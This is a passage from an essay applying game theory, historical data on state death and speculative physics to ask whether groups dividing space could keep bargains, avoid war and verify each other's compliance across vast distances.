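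If there were typically about 65 states, each had roughly a 0.5% chance of dying in any year. At that rate, a state would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. The risk varied widely between states, and about half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back. But value zones would have to last far longer than a thousand years, so even a very small yearly risk would matter.

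Fazal's figures may understate the earlier losses. Rorotoko's *Before Colonization* (2025) presents a new dataset that includes many African and Asian states missing from the usual lists. It shows that more states existed in 1825 than exist today, and that European colonialism then destroyed a great many of them.

*State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival, but *buffer states*, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die. Each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. In the example of A, B and C, the same distrust protects C, because A and B cannot safely agree on how to divide it. The difference may be that A and B consider what happens after the conquest, whereas real rivals often feared that they would lose the territory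 if they waited.

A balance among great powers did not always protect the country between them, because rivals sometimes agreed to divide it. Austria, Prussia and Russia partitioned Poland between 1772 and 1795, and it ceased to exist as an independent state for more than a century.

Violent state death virtually ceased after 1945, with exceptions such as North Vietnam's conquest of South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq's brief annexation of Kuwait in 1990. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, although these left the borders in place. She attributes most of the decline to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and helped to enforce, but she also thinks nuclear weapons and growing trade made conquest less attractive. If she is right, much of the decline depended on one unusually powerful state that was satisfied with its own borders, so the decline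 doesn't show that states can keep order as equals.

*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) casts doubt on the norm as an explanation. When it leaves out the developed world, it finds no decline in state death after 1945 among recognized states. The decline appears only among "territorial contenders", broadly groups that control territory without recognition as states. A norm that protects recognized states should have produced the opposite pattern. Much of the norm's apparent success may therefore be due to whatever has kept the peace among rich countries.

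The response to conquest has also depended on who the conqueror was. A large coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, other countries imposed sanctions and sent weapons but did not join the fighting. Fazal wanted them to keep up the pressure on Russia but thought protecting Ukraine's sovereignty was probably not worth a third world war, especially one that could become nuclear.

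## Parties strong enough to destroy one another

Other countries were reluctant to fight Russia over Ukraine partly because Russia has enough nuclear weapons to destroy them. The repeated games described earlier leave out this danger, because in all of them a cheated party survives and can punish the cheater in later rounds.

### When the victim is gone

Suppose Andy can cheat Earl in a way that destroys him. Andy gets 2 in that round, as before, but nobody retaliates afterwards. He also takes over Earl's zone, so he gets 1.5 in every later round, more than the 1 he would earn from honest dealing. At δ = 0.1, cheating is worth 2.2 to him and honesty 1.1. At δ = 0.9, cheating is worth 15.5 and honesty 10. Andy does better by cheating at every discount factor, and the more he cares about the future, the more he gains by destroying Earl.

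A third party could still punish Andy, but only if he cannot destroy it as well.

### War as a way to stop arming

In real wars the attacker can lose, and fighting destroys some of what the winner hoped to gain. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) showed in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that two well-informed, rational parties may fight anyway, because winning today can bring a permanent advantage.

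A simplified version of their model needs only two numbers besides δ. Earl and Andy divide an income of 1 equally in each round, and each spends g on arms to protect his share. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning. The loser gets nothing from then on. The winner gets a fraction φ of the whole income in every round, because the war has permanently destroyed the rest, and he no longer needs arms after the first round. For each of them, peace is worth (1/2 − g)/(1 − δ) and war is worth φ/(2(1 − δ)) − g. War is better if

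δ > (1 − φ)/(2g).

If φ is 0.8 and g is 0.2, the threshold for δ is 0.5. At δ = 0.3, peace is worth 0.43 to each side and war 0.37, so both prefer peace. At δ = 0.9, peace is worth 3 and war 3.8, so both prefer war. War destroys 0.2 of the income in each round but saves the 0.4 that the two sides would have spent on arms. Only patient parties prefer war because the destruction starts immediately, while the saving starts a round later. If φ were 0.5, war would destroy more in each round than it saved, and even patient parties would prefer peace.

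At δ = 0.9, armed peace is worth 6 to Earl and Andy together, while war is worth 7.6. Even if one side hands resources to the other to keep the peace, at least one of them expects to do better by fighting, however they divide the 6. Baliga and Sjostrom quote an older paper by Brito and Intriligator for the contrary view that both sides would be better off if the expected loser handed over resources without a war.

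They would do better still by disarming, since each would then get 0.5 per round instead of 0.3. But if Earl disarms and Andy secretly rearms, Andy can take everything. When φ is 0.8, he gains by doing this however little he cares about the future. Disarmament can therefore last only if each side would notice the other rearming in time to rearm too, whereas in ordinary trade it is enough to discover cheating afterwards.

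The model also assumes that each party cares only about its average income. War gives Earl an even chance of losing everything, and a group content with 0.3 a round has no reason to take that risk.

McBride and Skaperdas use a version in which war damages only the current round's income. War is then better than peace if δ > (1 − φ)/(2g + 1 − φ). With φ = 0.5 and g = 0.2, this threshold is 0.56, but if the same damage were permanent, war would not be better at any δ. The version with permanent damage suits a war that uses up stars, and the version with temporary damage suits a war that destroys things the winner can quickly rebuild.

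### An experiment on patience and war

In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested this version on 72 people, mostly students, in a Los Angeles laboratory. In each match, two people competed for 100 points a round. In the first round, each paid 30 points, representing spending on arms, and chose either to split the 100 points or to flip a coin for them. If both chose to split, each earned 20 in every round. If either chose to flip, the coin decided the winner, who earned 40 in the first round and 100 in every later one. The loser lost 30 in the first round and earned nothing after that.

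The participants knew the chance that the match would continue after each round, which represented δ. They chose only once per match, and the instructions used neutral words rather than the language of war. In theory, conflict gives a participant more points on average if the chance of continuing is above 1/3.

| Chance of another round | Average earnings from splitting | Average earnings from flipping | Participants who chose to flip | Matches settled peacefully |
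|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Peace was much rarer than the individual choices might suggest, because one person could start a conflict alone. The small difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. That is unsurprising because flipping paid better on average in both, though some cautious participants may have disliked the risk. The earlier draft, *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009), reports that 40 of the 72 participants chose conflict as often or more often each time the chance of continuing rose. Five never chose it and three always did.

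The experiment shows that people respond to these incentives when an experimenter sets them up. It provides little evidence about whether real rivals face them, because the rules guaranteed that a coin toss would eliminate one side forever. The participants also could not talk to each other or lose more than a few dollars.

McBride and Skaperdas cite real wars that continued long after both sides knew what they were facing. They argue that once the First World War had settled into the trenches, each side could see that a quick victory was impossible, yet neither made peace. Civil wars since 1945 have lasted more than seven years on average. The hope of lasting dominance could explain this, but so could leaders' fear for their own positions if they stopped fighting, and the examples do not distinguish between these explanations.

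### When armed rivals can coexist

In these models, a single war decides the outcome. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) asked when armed rivals can continue to coexist. He defined anarchy as a system in which parties can seize and defend resources without regulation by any authority, and he thought it could be orderly. In a book chapter of the same title, Hirshleifer (2009) counts relations between modern states as mainly anarchic, along with gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and animal territories.

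On Hirshleifer's account, anarchy lasts only if fighting is not too decisive and every party has enough income to survive. If these conditions fail, a hierarchy may form, or the parties may stop holding territory and consume whatever they can reach, as fish do in the open sea. A race for unclaimed stars would look much like the second outcome.

A *contest success function* makes "decisive" precise. It gives each side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, as a function of how much effort each side puts into fighting. In the form that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, takes from the economist Gordon Tullock, a side that commits C₁ against an opponent's C₂ wins with probability

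C₁ᵐ/(C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ).

The exponent m measures decisiveness. The table shows what an advantage is worth at different values of m.

| m | Chance of winning with 20% more effort | Chance of winning with twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 59% |
| 1 | 55% | 67% |
| 3 | 63% | 89% |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% |

In Niou and Ordeshook's model of the balance of power, the side with more resources always wins, which corresponds to the last row.

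Decisiveness (m) matters most when each side fights with resources it won in earlier rounds. Suppose that two sides always put the same share of their resources into fighting, and that the contest decides how they divide the resources for the next round. If one side starts with twice as much as the other and m is 0.5, its advantage shrinks to 1.41 times in the next round and then to 1.19. If m is 2, its advantage grows to 4 times, then 16, then 256, and the weaker side soon has almost nothing. In this example, the advantage shrinks whenever m is below 1 and grows whenever m is above 1.

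Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, reports that Hirshleifer's model breaks down at a decisiveness value above 1, and shows that anarchy can survive much more decisive fighting if each side is a group whose members each prefer to let the others fight. A value zone whose inhabitants argue about who should pay for a war may therefore be a safer neighbour than one that acts as a single agent.

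Decisive weapons also make arms races more expensive. In the appendix to their draft, McBride and Skaperdas let the parties choose how much to arm, and both choose an amount proportional to m and to the value of winning. If war destroys half of one round's income, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles their spending on arms. The parties can settle peacefully only if δ is below about 0.44 when m = 1, but up to nearly 0.75 when m = 0.1.

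Hirshleifer's second condition seems easier for value zones to meet, since a group with a whole galaxy is unlikely to lack the resources to survive. But an arms race could still use up much of what the group wanted to spend on other things.

Tullock's formula also makes complete disarmament impossible. If neither side spends anything on fighting, either can win everything by spending a tiny amount. Hirshleifer considers this unrealistic where the weaker side has refuges, where information is poor, or where the winner gets tired and distracted. For such cases he makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between the two efforts:

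1/(1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁))).

Here k measures decisiveness, and a side that makes no effort still keeps part of the prize, whose value is V. If both sides are disarmed, the first unit of effort gains a side kV/4. Peace without arms is therefore an equilibrium if V is at most 4/k, which is 100 when k = 0.04.

If one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, the first spends about 66 and wins 93% of the prize. The second spends nothing and keeps 7%, because it would have to spend more on resisting than it could win back. Value zones might end up in this position if one group wanted as many galaxies as possible and its neighbour would be satisfied with one.

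### A war between galaxies

How decisive a war is depends on the parties' weapons and the distance between them. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a 2025 essay that the defender would have a large advantage in a war between galaxies. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, has set out the argument in detail. In the scenario, two civilizations each use the energy of every star in their own galaxy and have already invented everything useful that known physics allows. To help the attacker, the galaxies are assumed to be neighbours, 2.5 million light years apart, about the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda.

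The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser. To focus a beam on a single planet at that distance, it would need a mirror one or two million kilometres across, roughly as wide as the Sun. A civilization that can enclose stars could plausibly build one. If it coordinated lasers throughout its galaxy, Wiblin reports, it could deliver 10³⁵ watts to one target. At that power, delivering the roughly 10³² joules needed to blow the Earth apart would take about a millisecond, though Wiblin says a few microseconds. The victims would get no warning, because no signal could arrive before the beam did.

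The attacker has difficulty aiming because it sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars, planets and anything built around them move predictably enough to hit, but a habitat that changes course at random is much safer. If it alters its speed by one kilometre per second, it could be anywhere within about 17 light years of where the attacker expects it when the beam arrives.

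The attacker could try to burn everything in that region, but rough arithmetic suggests this would be very slow. Suppose it needs to deliver enough energy to boil away about 15 centimetres of steel. Using the full 10³⁵ watts, it would need about 250 years to cover the region where one habitat might be, and about two billion years to cover the whole disc of a galaxy 100,000 light years across. But the habitat has to change its speed substantially. If the change were only one metre per second, the attacker could cover the region in about two hours.

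A *relativistic projectile* is an object moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. It needs no explosives to destroy whatever it hits. With small thrusters and sensors, it can pick out a single habitat and steer towards it during the last tens of thousands of years of its flight. But light from the launch arrives first, so a defender could have up to about 280,000 years of warning of a projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light.

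The defender can use lasers to blind the projectile's sensors, melt its surface and push it sideways, without having to destroy it. If the lasers gave it a sideways speed of one metre per second when it was 1,000 light years away, it would miss by 35 million kilometres unless it could steer back. Pushing it off course takes far less energy than launching it did. The defender could also scatter dust along the likely routes. At 90% of the speed of light, a single gram of dust would hit the projectile with the energy of a 28-kiloton bomb.

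Invasion fleets do worst because they have to stop. They must carry their braking fuel with them, and accelerating that fuel takes more fuel. To stop from 90% of light speed, a rocket whose exhaust moves at a tenth of light speed would have to start braking with a mass of about 2.5 million tonnes for every tonne it delivered. Even a perfect rocket, with light as its exhaust, would need more than 4 tonnes.

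A braking fleet would also be easy to see. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?*, points out that it must fire its exhaust towards the defender, probably for thousands of years. Braking by drag on a magnetic sail would radiate in all directions. Any ships that survived would then face an entire galaxy's industry, with their own supplies millions of light years behind them. Millidge expects such fleets to be useful only late in a war, after other weapons have badly weakened the defender.

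A cautious civilization would therefore move its people away from stars and planets. It would pull hydrogen out of its stars and distribute it among billions of habitats on changing orbits, each with enough fusion fuel for billions of years. Millidge writes that attacking such a civilization would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog." The civilization would also watch for incoming objects and keep hidden weapons to strike back.

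If he is right, a group would usually lose more than it gained by conquest, even if its wants were unlimited. Wiblin gives the example of an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would make more by using and defending its own galaxy than by invading the next one. Whoever settled a galaxy first would probably keep it, so the division of space would depend largely on what happened during the few million years when groups were still claiming territory.

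### Doubts about the defender's advantage

Structures that capture a star's energy efficiently are large and stay near the star, so they are easy targets. Scattered habitats are safer, but Wiblin acknowledges that they use energy less efficiently, and nobody knows by how much. If the loss were large, two groups that trusted each other could both gain by living around their stars, but either could then destroy the other's civilization. Their position would resemble that of Earl and Andy after disarming.

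Some groups could not scatter without giving up what they value. The majority in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example wants something like a very good version of ordinary human life, which might include living on planets. Another group might want a beautiful region left alone, which would rule out taking its stars apart. These groups would depend much more on their neighbours' restraint than a group content to run computers in deep space.

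Faster projectiles also reduce the defender's warning. Increasing their speed from 90% to 99.9% of the speed of light cuts the maximum warning between the two galaxies from about 280,000 years to 2,500. If the defender first spots the projectile 1,000 light years away, the warning falls from 111 years to one. The attacker needs about 17 times as much energy per projectile, but the shorter warning might well be worth the extra energy. Wiblin's estimate that a defender would have decades or centuries to respond to projectiles already inside its galaxy therefore depends on how fast they are.

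Small probes weaken the case against invasion. A one-tonne probe that braked from 90% of light speed over 1,000 years would shed about 4 gigawatts on average, roughly the output of a few large nuclear reactors. A defender might struggle to notice that in a whole galaxy. If the probe could build copies of itself from local material, it could start a war from inside the defender's territory. Wiblin calls this the attacker's ideal and thinks a galaxy-wide monitoring system could find and destroy such probes, but the system would have to work almost perfectly, even under bombardment. This seems to be the weakest point in the argument for the defender, because a single missed probe could be enough to start that war.

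The defender's advantage is also smaller when the two sides are closer. Two groups 10 light years apart see each other with a delay of only 10 years, and a beam takes another 10 to arrive. In those 20 years, a habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre per second would end up at most about 4 times the Earth's distance from the Sun away from where the attacker expected it. An attacker with the output of a single Sun could burn everything in that region in about a year. Zones that each held one star would therefore be much less secure than zones that each held a galaxy.

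The political scientist Daniel Deudney and Wiblin are both pessimistic about space, but their views are easier to reconcile with Millidge's when distance is considered. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney warned against colonizing the solar system, partly because anyone who can steer asteroids away from the Earth can also steer them towards it. He is concerned with neighbours who can reach each other in months or years, and with a planet that cannot move out of the way. Wiblin agrees that humanity is extremely vulnerable while it lives on a single planet. Millidge's argument does not show that groups would be safe during this early period, when they might be negotiating the division of space.

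In a 2018 paper on space colonization and suffering, the philosopher Émile Torres argued more broadly that colonists would evolve into different species with different values, too far apart for any common government to control, and that fear of one another's weapons would drive them to war. Strong defences remove much of that fear but not the differences in values, and some groups might want to destroy what their neighbours had built even if they could not take it.

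### Retaliation by surviving forces

A party that cannot prevent its own destruction may still be able to deter it by threatening to retaliate. A country has what nuclear strategists call a *second-strike capability* if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to do terrible damage in return. The weapons and somebody or something to fire them must survive, even if the rest of the society does not.

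Suppose that Earl and Andy each have a zone worth 100. Andy could destroy Earl in a surprise attack and take what remained of his zone, worth 60, which would leave Andy with 160. If Earl's surviving weapons would then destroy all 160, the attack would be a bad gamble for Andy whenever the chance of retaliation was above 3/8. If they would destroy only 80, the chance would have to be above 3/4. In general, an attack is a bad gamble if the chance of retaliation multiplied by the damage it would do is greater than the gain.

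Without such weapons, a surprise attack can be worthwhile even if war is extremely destructive. In the model based on Garfinkel and Skaperdas, war was never better than peace when it destroyed half of everything, because each side had only an even chance of winning. But if whoever struck first won nine times out of ten, attacking would be better than peace whenever δ was above 1/4. Each side would know this and have a reason to strike before the other did. This is Hobbes's argument for attacking first, which hidden weapons counter by making a first strike much less useful.

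Earl's threat also has to be credible. Once Andy has destroyed Earl's zone, retaliating will not bring it back. Earl could set up machines that retaliate automatically and make sure Andy knows about them, but a false alarm could then start a war nobody wanted. Being known to want revenge might also make Earl's threat credible. *The Costs of Conflict*, a follow-up to McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, describes a similar argument by Amegashie and Runkel (2012) that people may be less inclined to start a war if they expect it to provoke costly revenge later.

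Between galaxies, the measures that protect a defender from attack also protect an attacker from retaliation. If Andy has scattered his people among billions of moving habitats, Earl's surviving lasers can do little damage to them. Andy's lasers are more exposed, since they need energy from stars, and Earl can predict where the stars will be. But Andy could move his people away from the lasers in the millions of years before the retaliation arrived. Retaliation would therefore be most useful between groups that both had something valuable they could not move.

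### An attacker who wants destruction

These calculations assume that the attacker wants to gain resources or keep its own. A group that hates what its neighbour is doing may attack even if it gains no resources and loses some of its own. Suppose Andy believes that Earl's zone is full of terrible suffering. He can destroy the whole zone, but he would lose 20 in the attack and 80 to Earl's retaliation. If Andy cared only about resources, he would not attack, because he would lose 100 and gain nothing. But if destroying Earl's zone is worth more than 100 to him, he will attack even though he expects Earl to retaliate.

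Andy's task is also easier than a conqueror's because he does not have to stop in Earl's galaxy, hold territory or leave anything intact. Lasers and projectiles would be enough against anything that stayed in one place. Scattering his habitats would still help Earl. If an attack could destroy only 1% of them, it would be worth only a hundredth as much to Andy.

Wiblin treats such an attacker as the one likely exception to the argument that war between galaxies would be irrational. He says even this attacker might hold back, because the war would be visible across the observable universe and could draw in other civilizations. The attacker might also lose less by negotiating. If the practice Andy objects to is worth only 10 to Earl, Andy could pay him 15 to give it up, and both would be better off than if they fought.

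This works only if Andy can check that Earl has stopped, and their bargain over hedonium had the same problem. Earl must also be willing to trade away whatever Andy objects to. If Andy objects to Earl's existence, or if the practice is the reason Earl wanted a galaxy, there may be no deal that both would accept.

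## Rare contact, long delays and little to trade

Distance makes a zone harder to attack, but it also makes a cheat harder to punish. If Andy breaks his bargain with Earl, Earl can't respond until the news reaches him, and neither the news nor his response can travel faster than light.

### The honesty condition in years

With the running payoffs, Andy stays honest if he values a payoff one round later at least half as much as the same payoff now. Between distant zones, a round lasts as long as it takes Earl to hear of any cheating and his response to reach Andy.

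Suppose that honest dealing is worth 1 a year to Andy, cheating an honest partner is worth 2 a year, and a message takes d years each way. If Andy cheats, he gets 2 a year for 2d years and nothing after that. At a yearly discount rate r, honesty is worth 1/r to him and cheating is worth 2(1 − e^(−2rd))/r. He therefore stays honest if e^(−2rd) ≥ 1/2, which is the same as

2rd ≤ ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

| Distance | Years before a response arrives | Highest r at which honesty pays |
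|---|---|---|
| Nearest star (4.25 light years) | 8.5 | 8.2% |
| 100 light years | 200 | 0.35% |
| Across the Milky Way (100,000) | 200,000 | 0.00035% |
| Andromeda (2.5 million) | 5 million | 0.000014% |

Many human businesses could meet the limit for the nearest star. To meet the limit for Andromeda, Andy would have to value a payoff 5 million years away, more than ten times as long as our species has existed, at least half as much as an immediate one.

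These limits assume that whatever Earl supplies has to travel to Andy. In the hedonium bargain, Andy may care about the hedonium from the moment Earl makes it. If so, he starts to lose as soon as Earl stops, after d years rather than 2d, and each limit doubles. This makes little practical difference for Andromeda.

Cooperation is possible in theory even when news is delayed. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, showed that if news always arrives within some fixed time, patient enough parties can sustain any outcome that patient parties could sustain without the delay. The parties divide their deals into separate series and space the deals in each series far enough apart that all the news about one arrives before the next. Each series then works like a game without delay between less patient parties. Ellison's traders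 used similar series to make themselves less patient on purpose, whereas here the reduced patience is a side effect of waiting for news.

An experiment suggests that people also cooperate less when they can't respond quickly. In Friedman and Oprea (2012), *A Continuous Dilemma*, students played 60-second prisoner's dilemmas. When they could respond to each other's moves almost instantly, a typical pair cooperated about 90% of the time. When the minute contained only eight rounds, they cooperated less than half as much, and when it contained only one, they almost never cooperated. Standard theory predicts constant cheating in all these versions, because everyone knew when the minute would end. But a player who can respond quickly loses very little by waiting for the other to cheat first.

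Every version of the game lasted the same total time, so only the number of responses that fitted into it varied. By that measure, even very distant zones might do well. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagined a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light years across that includes our own. Delegates would travel as digital copies and take up to 55 million years each way. If the galaxies stayed in contact for a trillion years, they would have time for about 10,000 meetings. Tomasik notes that this ignores the expansion of space, so the real number may be lower. Expansion would also create a last meeting that everyone could foresee. But 10,000 rounds would be enough for long cooperation if each party slightly suspected the others of being sticklers, as in the earlier example.

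### Whether the partner will last

Besides impatience, r includes the yearly chance that the dealings will end, perhaps because Earl's zone collapses or a later government there forgets or drops the bargain. Without that risk, a group that cared equally about all times could deal honestly at any distance. A perfectly patient Andy therefore meets the honesty condition only if there is at least an even chance that both sides and their policies will last for 2d years.

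Between 1816 and 1945, very roughly 0.5% of states ceased to exist each year. Two perfectly patient states with that risk would have an even chance of both surviving for 69 years, long enough for honest dealing across about 35 light years. States do not seem to become safer with age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, found that the risk of a state ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off. The study covered 324 premodern states from five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Some states lasted for millennia, but even a constant yearly risk makes survival unlikely over a long enough period. A bargain with Andromeda would require each side to have an even chance of lasting 10 million years.

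Artificial intelligence might make institutions that durable. In *AGI and lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could make it feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Such institutions could store many copies of their values and compare them to correct errors. Tomasik had doubted that digital agents who keep learning for billions of years could reliably preserve their goals, and expected galaxies out of contact to drift apart. Error correction partly answers this doubt, but only for groups that never want their values to change.

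Durable values would keep r low, but they would not by themselves make Andy honest. An institution could keep the goal of making hedonium unchanged for a trillion years and still break its promises whenever that produced more hedonium.

### Finding out and responding in time

The bargain between Earl and Andy faces two separate problems, verification and delay. If they lived next door, Earl could respond to cheating at once, but he still might not be able to tell what Andy's computers were running. If he could see inside the computers from Earth, he would know exactly what Andy had done, but only after Andy had run hedonium for two million years. Forethought adds that the news might take even longer to reach Andy's other trading partners. A judge who kept records would not help much, because the records would travel no faster than the news.

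The two problems combine in a simple way. Suppose that Earl has only a chance q of ever finding out. Andy then stays honest if

q × e^(−2rd) ≥ 1/2.

At the nearest star, with r at 2%, Earl needs at least a 59% chance (q) of finding out that Andy cheated in order to deter him. If q is below one half, Andy cheats no matter how patient he is or how close they live.

Earl may also need time to collect evidence. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) models parties who agree to vary their moves at random in fixed proportions, so no single move proves cheating. Each party keeps testing whether the other's record fits the agreement, and punishes permanently once the evidence of cheating is strong enough. Sports authorities similarly test whether an athlete's blood values over several years fit natural variation.

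In this model, the time a test takes adds to the delay. If Earl needed ten extra years to be sure, the highest r for the nearest star would fall from 8.2% to 3.7%. For Andromeda, even 10,000 extra years would lower the limit by only 0.2% of its value, so Earl could test very thoroughly. He also has to allow for false alarms. With the running payoffs, a 5% chance of eventually punishing an honest partner would raise the threshold for δ from 0.5 to 0.525, because honesty is worth less to Andy if Earl may punish him anyway.

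Earl could also choose a promise that is easier to check. Andy might agree to leave a nebula untouched, which Earl could confirm with a telescope, or to send a mathematical proof, which Earl could check himself. The superpowers did much the same in 1963 when they banned the nuclear tests that each could easily detect. But the parties may then have to give up the bargain they wanted most.

The philosopher Toby Ord describes a further problem of trust in *Moral Trade* (2015). In his example, Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each has to trust that the other is keeping the agreement, which Ord calls *factual trust*. Each also has to trust that the other would not have done the same thing anyway, which he calls *counterfactual trust*. If Paul was about to give up meat regardless, Victoria gets nothing in return for her donations.

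Inspections show only what Paul does, so they do not solve this. Ord thinks longer agreements make it worse, since it is hard to predict what anyone would otherwise be doing years from now. He expects counterfactual trust to work best for actions that take about a year or less, between people who know each other's character. Earl would have to judge what Andy's successors would have wanted over millions of years if the bargain had never existed.

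A party's moral views also affect how far others can trust it. Ord notes that if nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it would not harm a party's reputation, most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, imply that the party should break the deal whenever that does more good. Total utilitarians would therefore be riskier partners at a distance than a group known to believe that promises are binding whatever the results.

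### How much there is to lose

Even a prompt and certain embargo deters only those who gain from trade. Tomasik uses an example about wild animals to show where such gains could come from. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering even if this means eliminating most wild habitats. If they fight, each side has a 50% chance of winning total control. Each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting is worth 50 to each on average.

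The two sides could agree to eliminate 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. They would keep some members of every species and add robot animals and simulations that do not suffer. Both sides gain because each gives up what matters least to it, and Tomasik supposes that the deal might be worth a guaranteed 60 to each.

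The bond depends on how much better the compromise is than the alternative. Suppose the compromise is worth 60 a year to Andy, its collapse would leave him with 50, and he can get 70 for as long as he cheats unnoticed. The earlier formula then gives a threshold of (70 − 60)/(70 − 50), or 1/2, as in the running game. If the compromise were worth only 51 and cheating 61, he would still gain 10 a year by cheating, but the threshold would rise to 0.91. At the nearest star, Andy would then stay honest only if r were about 1.1% or less, instead of 8.2% or less.

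A stronger party may also gain less from a compromise. Tomasik describes a case where the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. A standard bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, gives them about 88 and 34. The ecologists gain about 8 and the welfarists about 14, so the stronger side has less to lose if the compromise fails.

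Some groups have nothing to gain from a deal. Tomasik imagines one group that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples, each valuing its product in proportion to the amount. If the paperclip group is twice as strong, it could take two-thirds of the resources for certain or fight with a two-thirds chance of winning everything. If fighting destroys nothing, both options are worth the same to it, and a deal gives neither group a reason to keep it.

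Groups like these can still trade if they need different materials. The paperclip makers need planets with iron and carbon, while a group that runs simulations mostly needs energy from stars. But once they have exchanged planets for stars, they may need nothing more from each other. Each would then have to rely on its own defences to keep what it got.

In Forethought's 2025 essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest another source of gains. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. They call this a *hybrid good*. Suppose each group controls half the resources, and hybrids produce a fraction h of the bliss, and the same fraction of the wisdom, that specialized beings would produce with the same resources. Each group gets 50 if each makes only what it wants, and 100h if both make hybrids. A group that secretly makes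 specialized beings while the other makes hybrids gets 50 + 50h. Honesty therefore requires a δ of at least (1 − h)/h. This minimum is 0.25 if h is 0.8, but 0.82 if h is 0.55. If h is 0.5 or less, making hybrids offers no gain.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect few good hybrids between groups with linear values, meaning groups that value resources in proportion to their amount. Apparent similarity between the groups' values does not help much. For example, two groups that both value worship but disagree about which god to worship may have less to trade with each other than either has with environmentalists.

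Wealth could make this problem more common. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, points out that once rich groups have satisfied the wants that have limits, they may be left mainly with linear ones. A group with no linear wants might be content with a single galaxy and need nothing from anyone. It would lose little from an embargo, but it would also gain little by cheating.

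The zones might also have little new to tell each other. Radio and laser signals could carry scientific discoveries easily, but in Wiblin's scenario of war between galaxies, both civilizations have already invented everything useful. They could still exchange art or histories, or keep backup copies of each other's people in case of disaster. Backups could create a lasting bond, because a group that cares about survival would want its partner to keep its backups safe indefinitely.

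### Small steps, deposits and observers

Exchanging in small steps limits what Earl can lose. He could make a hundredth of the promised hedonium, wait for evidence that Andy had done his part, and then make the next hundredth. But at 5 million years a step, the whole exchange with Andromeda would take 500 million years, and both Earl and Andy would know which step was the last.

Trading continuously on a small scale instead would not by itself make Andy more honest, because halving the volume of trade halves both what he gains by cheating and what he stands to lose. Starting small helps only if trade then grows, so that Andy has more to lose later than he can take now. If trade grows at a yearly rate g, the honesty condition becomes 2(r − g)d ≤ ln 2. At the nearest star, a party with an r of 10% is too impatient to deal honestly at a constant volume, but growth of 2% a year would be just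 enough to keep it honest. The growth has to continue, though. Between Earth and Andromeda, growth of only 0.0001% a year would multiply trade about 150 times before a single response arrived, so the parties would soon run out of resources to trade.

A deposit gives each party more to lose by breaking a deal. Ord suggests that the parties to a moral trade each put money into escrow and forfeit it if they don't keep their side. A large enough deposit can work even if a breach is unlikely to be discovered. The goods that Maghribi traders left with one another served much the same purpose.

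Suppose Andy keeps something he values in Earl's zone, and Earl will destroy it if he learns that Andy has cheated. For the nearest star, with an r of 10%, a deposit worth a little over two years of honest trade would keep Andy honest. For Andromeda, with an r of 0.00002%, the deposit would have to be worth about 2.2 million years of trade. If r were 1% instead, the number of years would have more than 10,000 digits, because someone that impatient would hardly care about losing something millions of years from now.

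Moving the deposit closer to Andy would shorten the delay, but he could then take it back. A local custodian strong enough to stop him would be a guardian with power to compel, which is a much bigger concession than a deposit.

A deposit that Earl could use would also give him a reason to accuse Andy falsely. A hostage that Andy values but Earl cannot use, such as a monument or an archive, is safer. But Earl could still threaten to destroy it unless Andy made new concessions, much as Alice extorts Bob by threatening to mistreat animals. If each side holds a hostage of similar value, neither can make such a threat without risking the one it gave up. Using people as hostages would be worse, because carrying out the punishment would harm people who had not cheated anyone.

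Observers could help with verification. Tomasik considers sending representatives of every faction to each galaxy as inspectors, but asks what would stop the hosts from destroying them. The hosts might have to prove at the next congress that they had not interfered, though he doubts that anyone could check this.

If the observers send regular reports and Earl treats silence as evidence of cheating, Andy gains nothing by destroying them. But he could capture them and forge their reports, or show them one set of computers while he cheats on another. Observers who live in Andromeda for millions of years may also come to share Andy's values. Even if they stayed honest, their reports would still take 2.5 million years to reach Earth.

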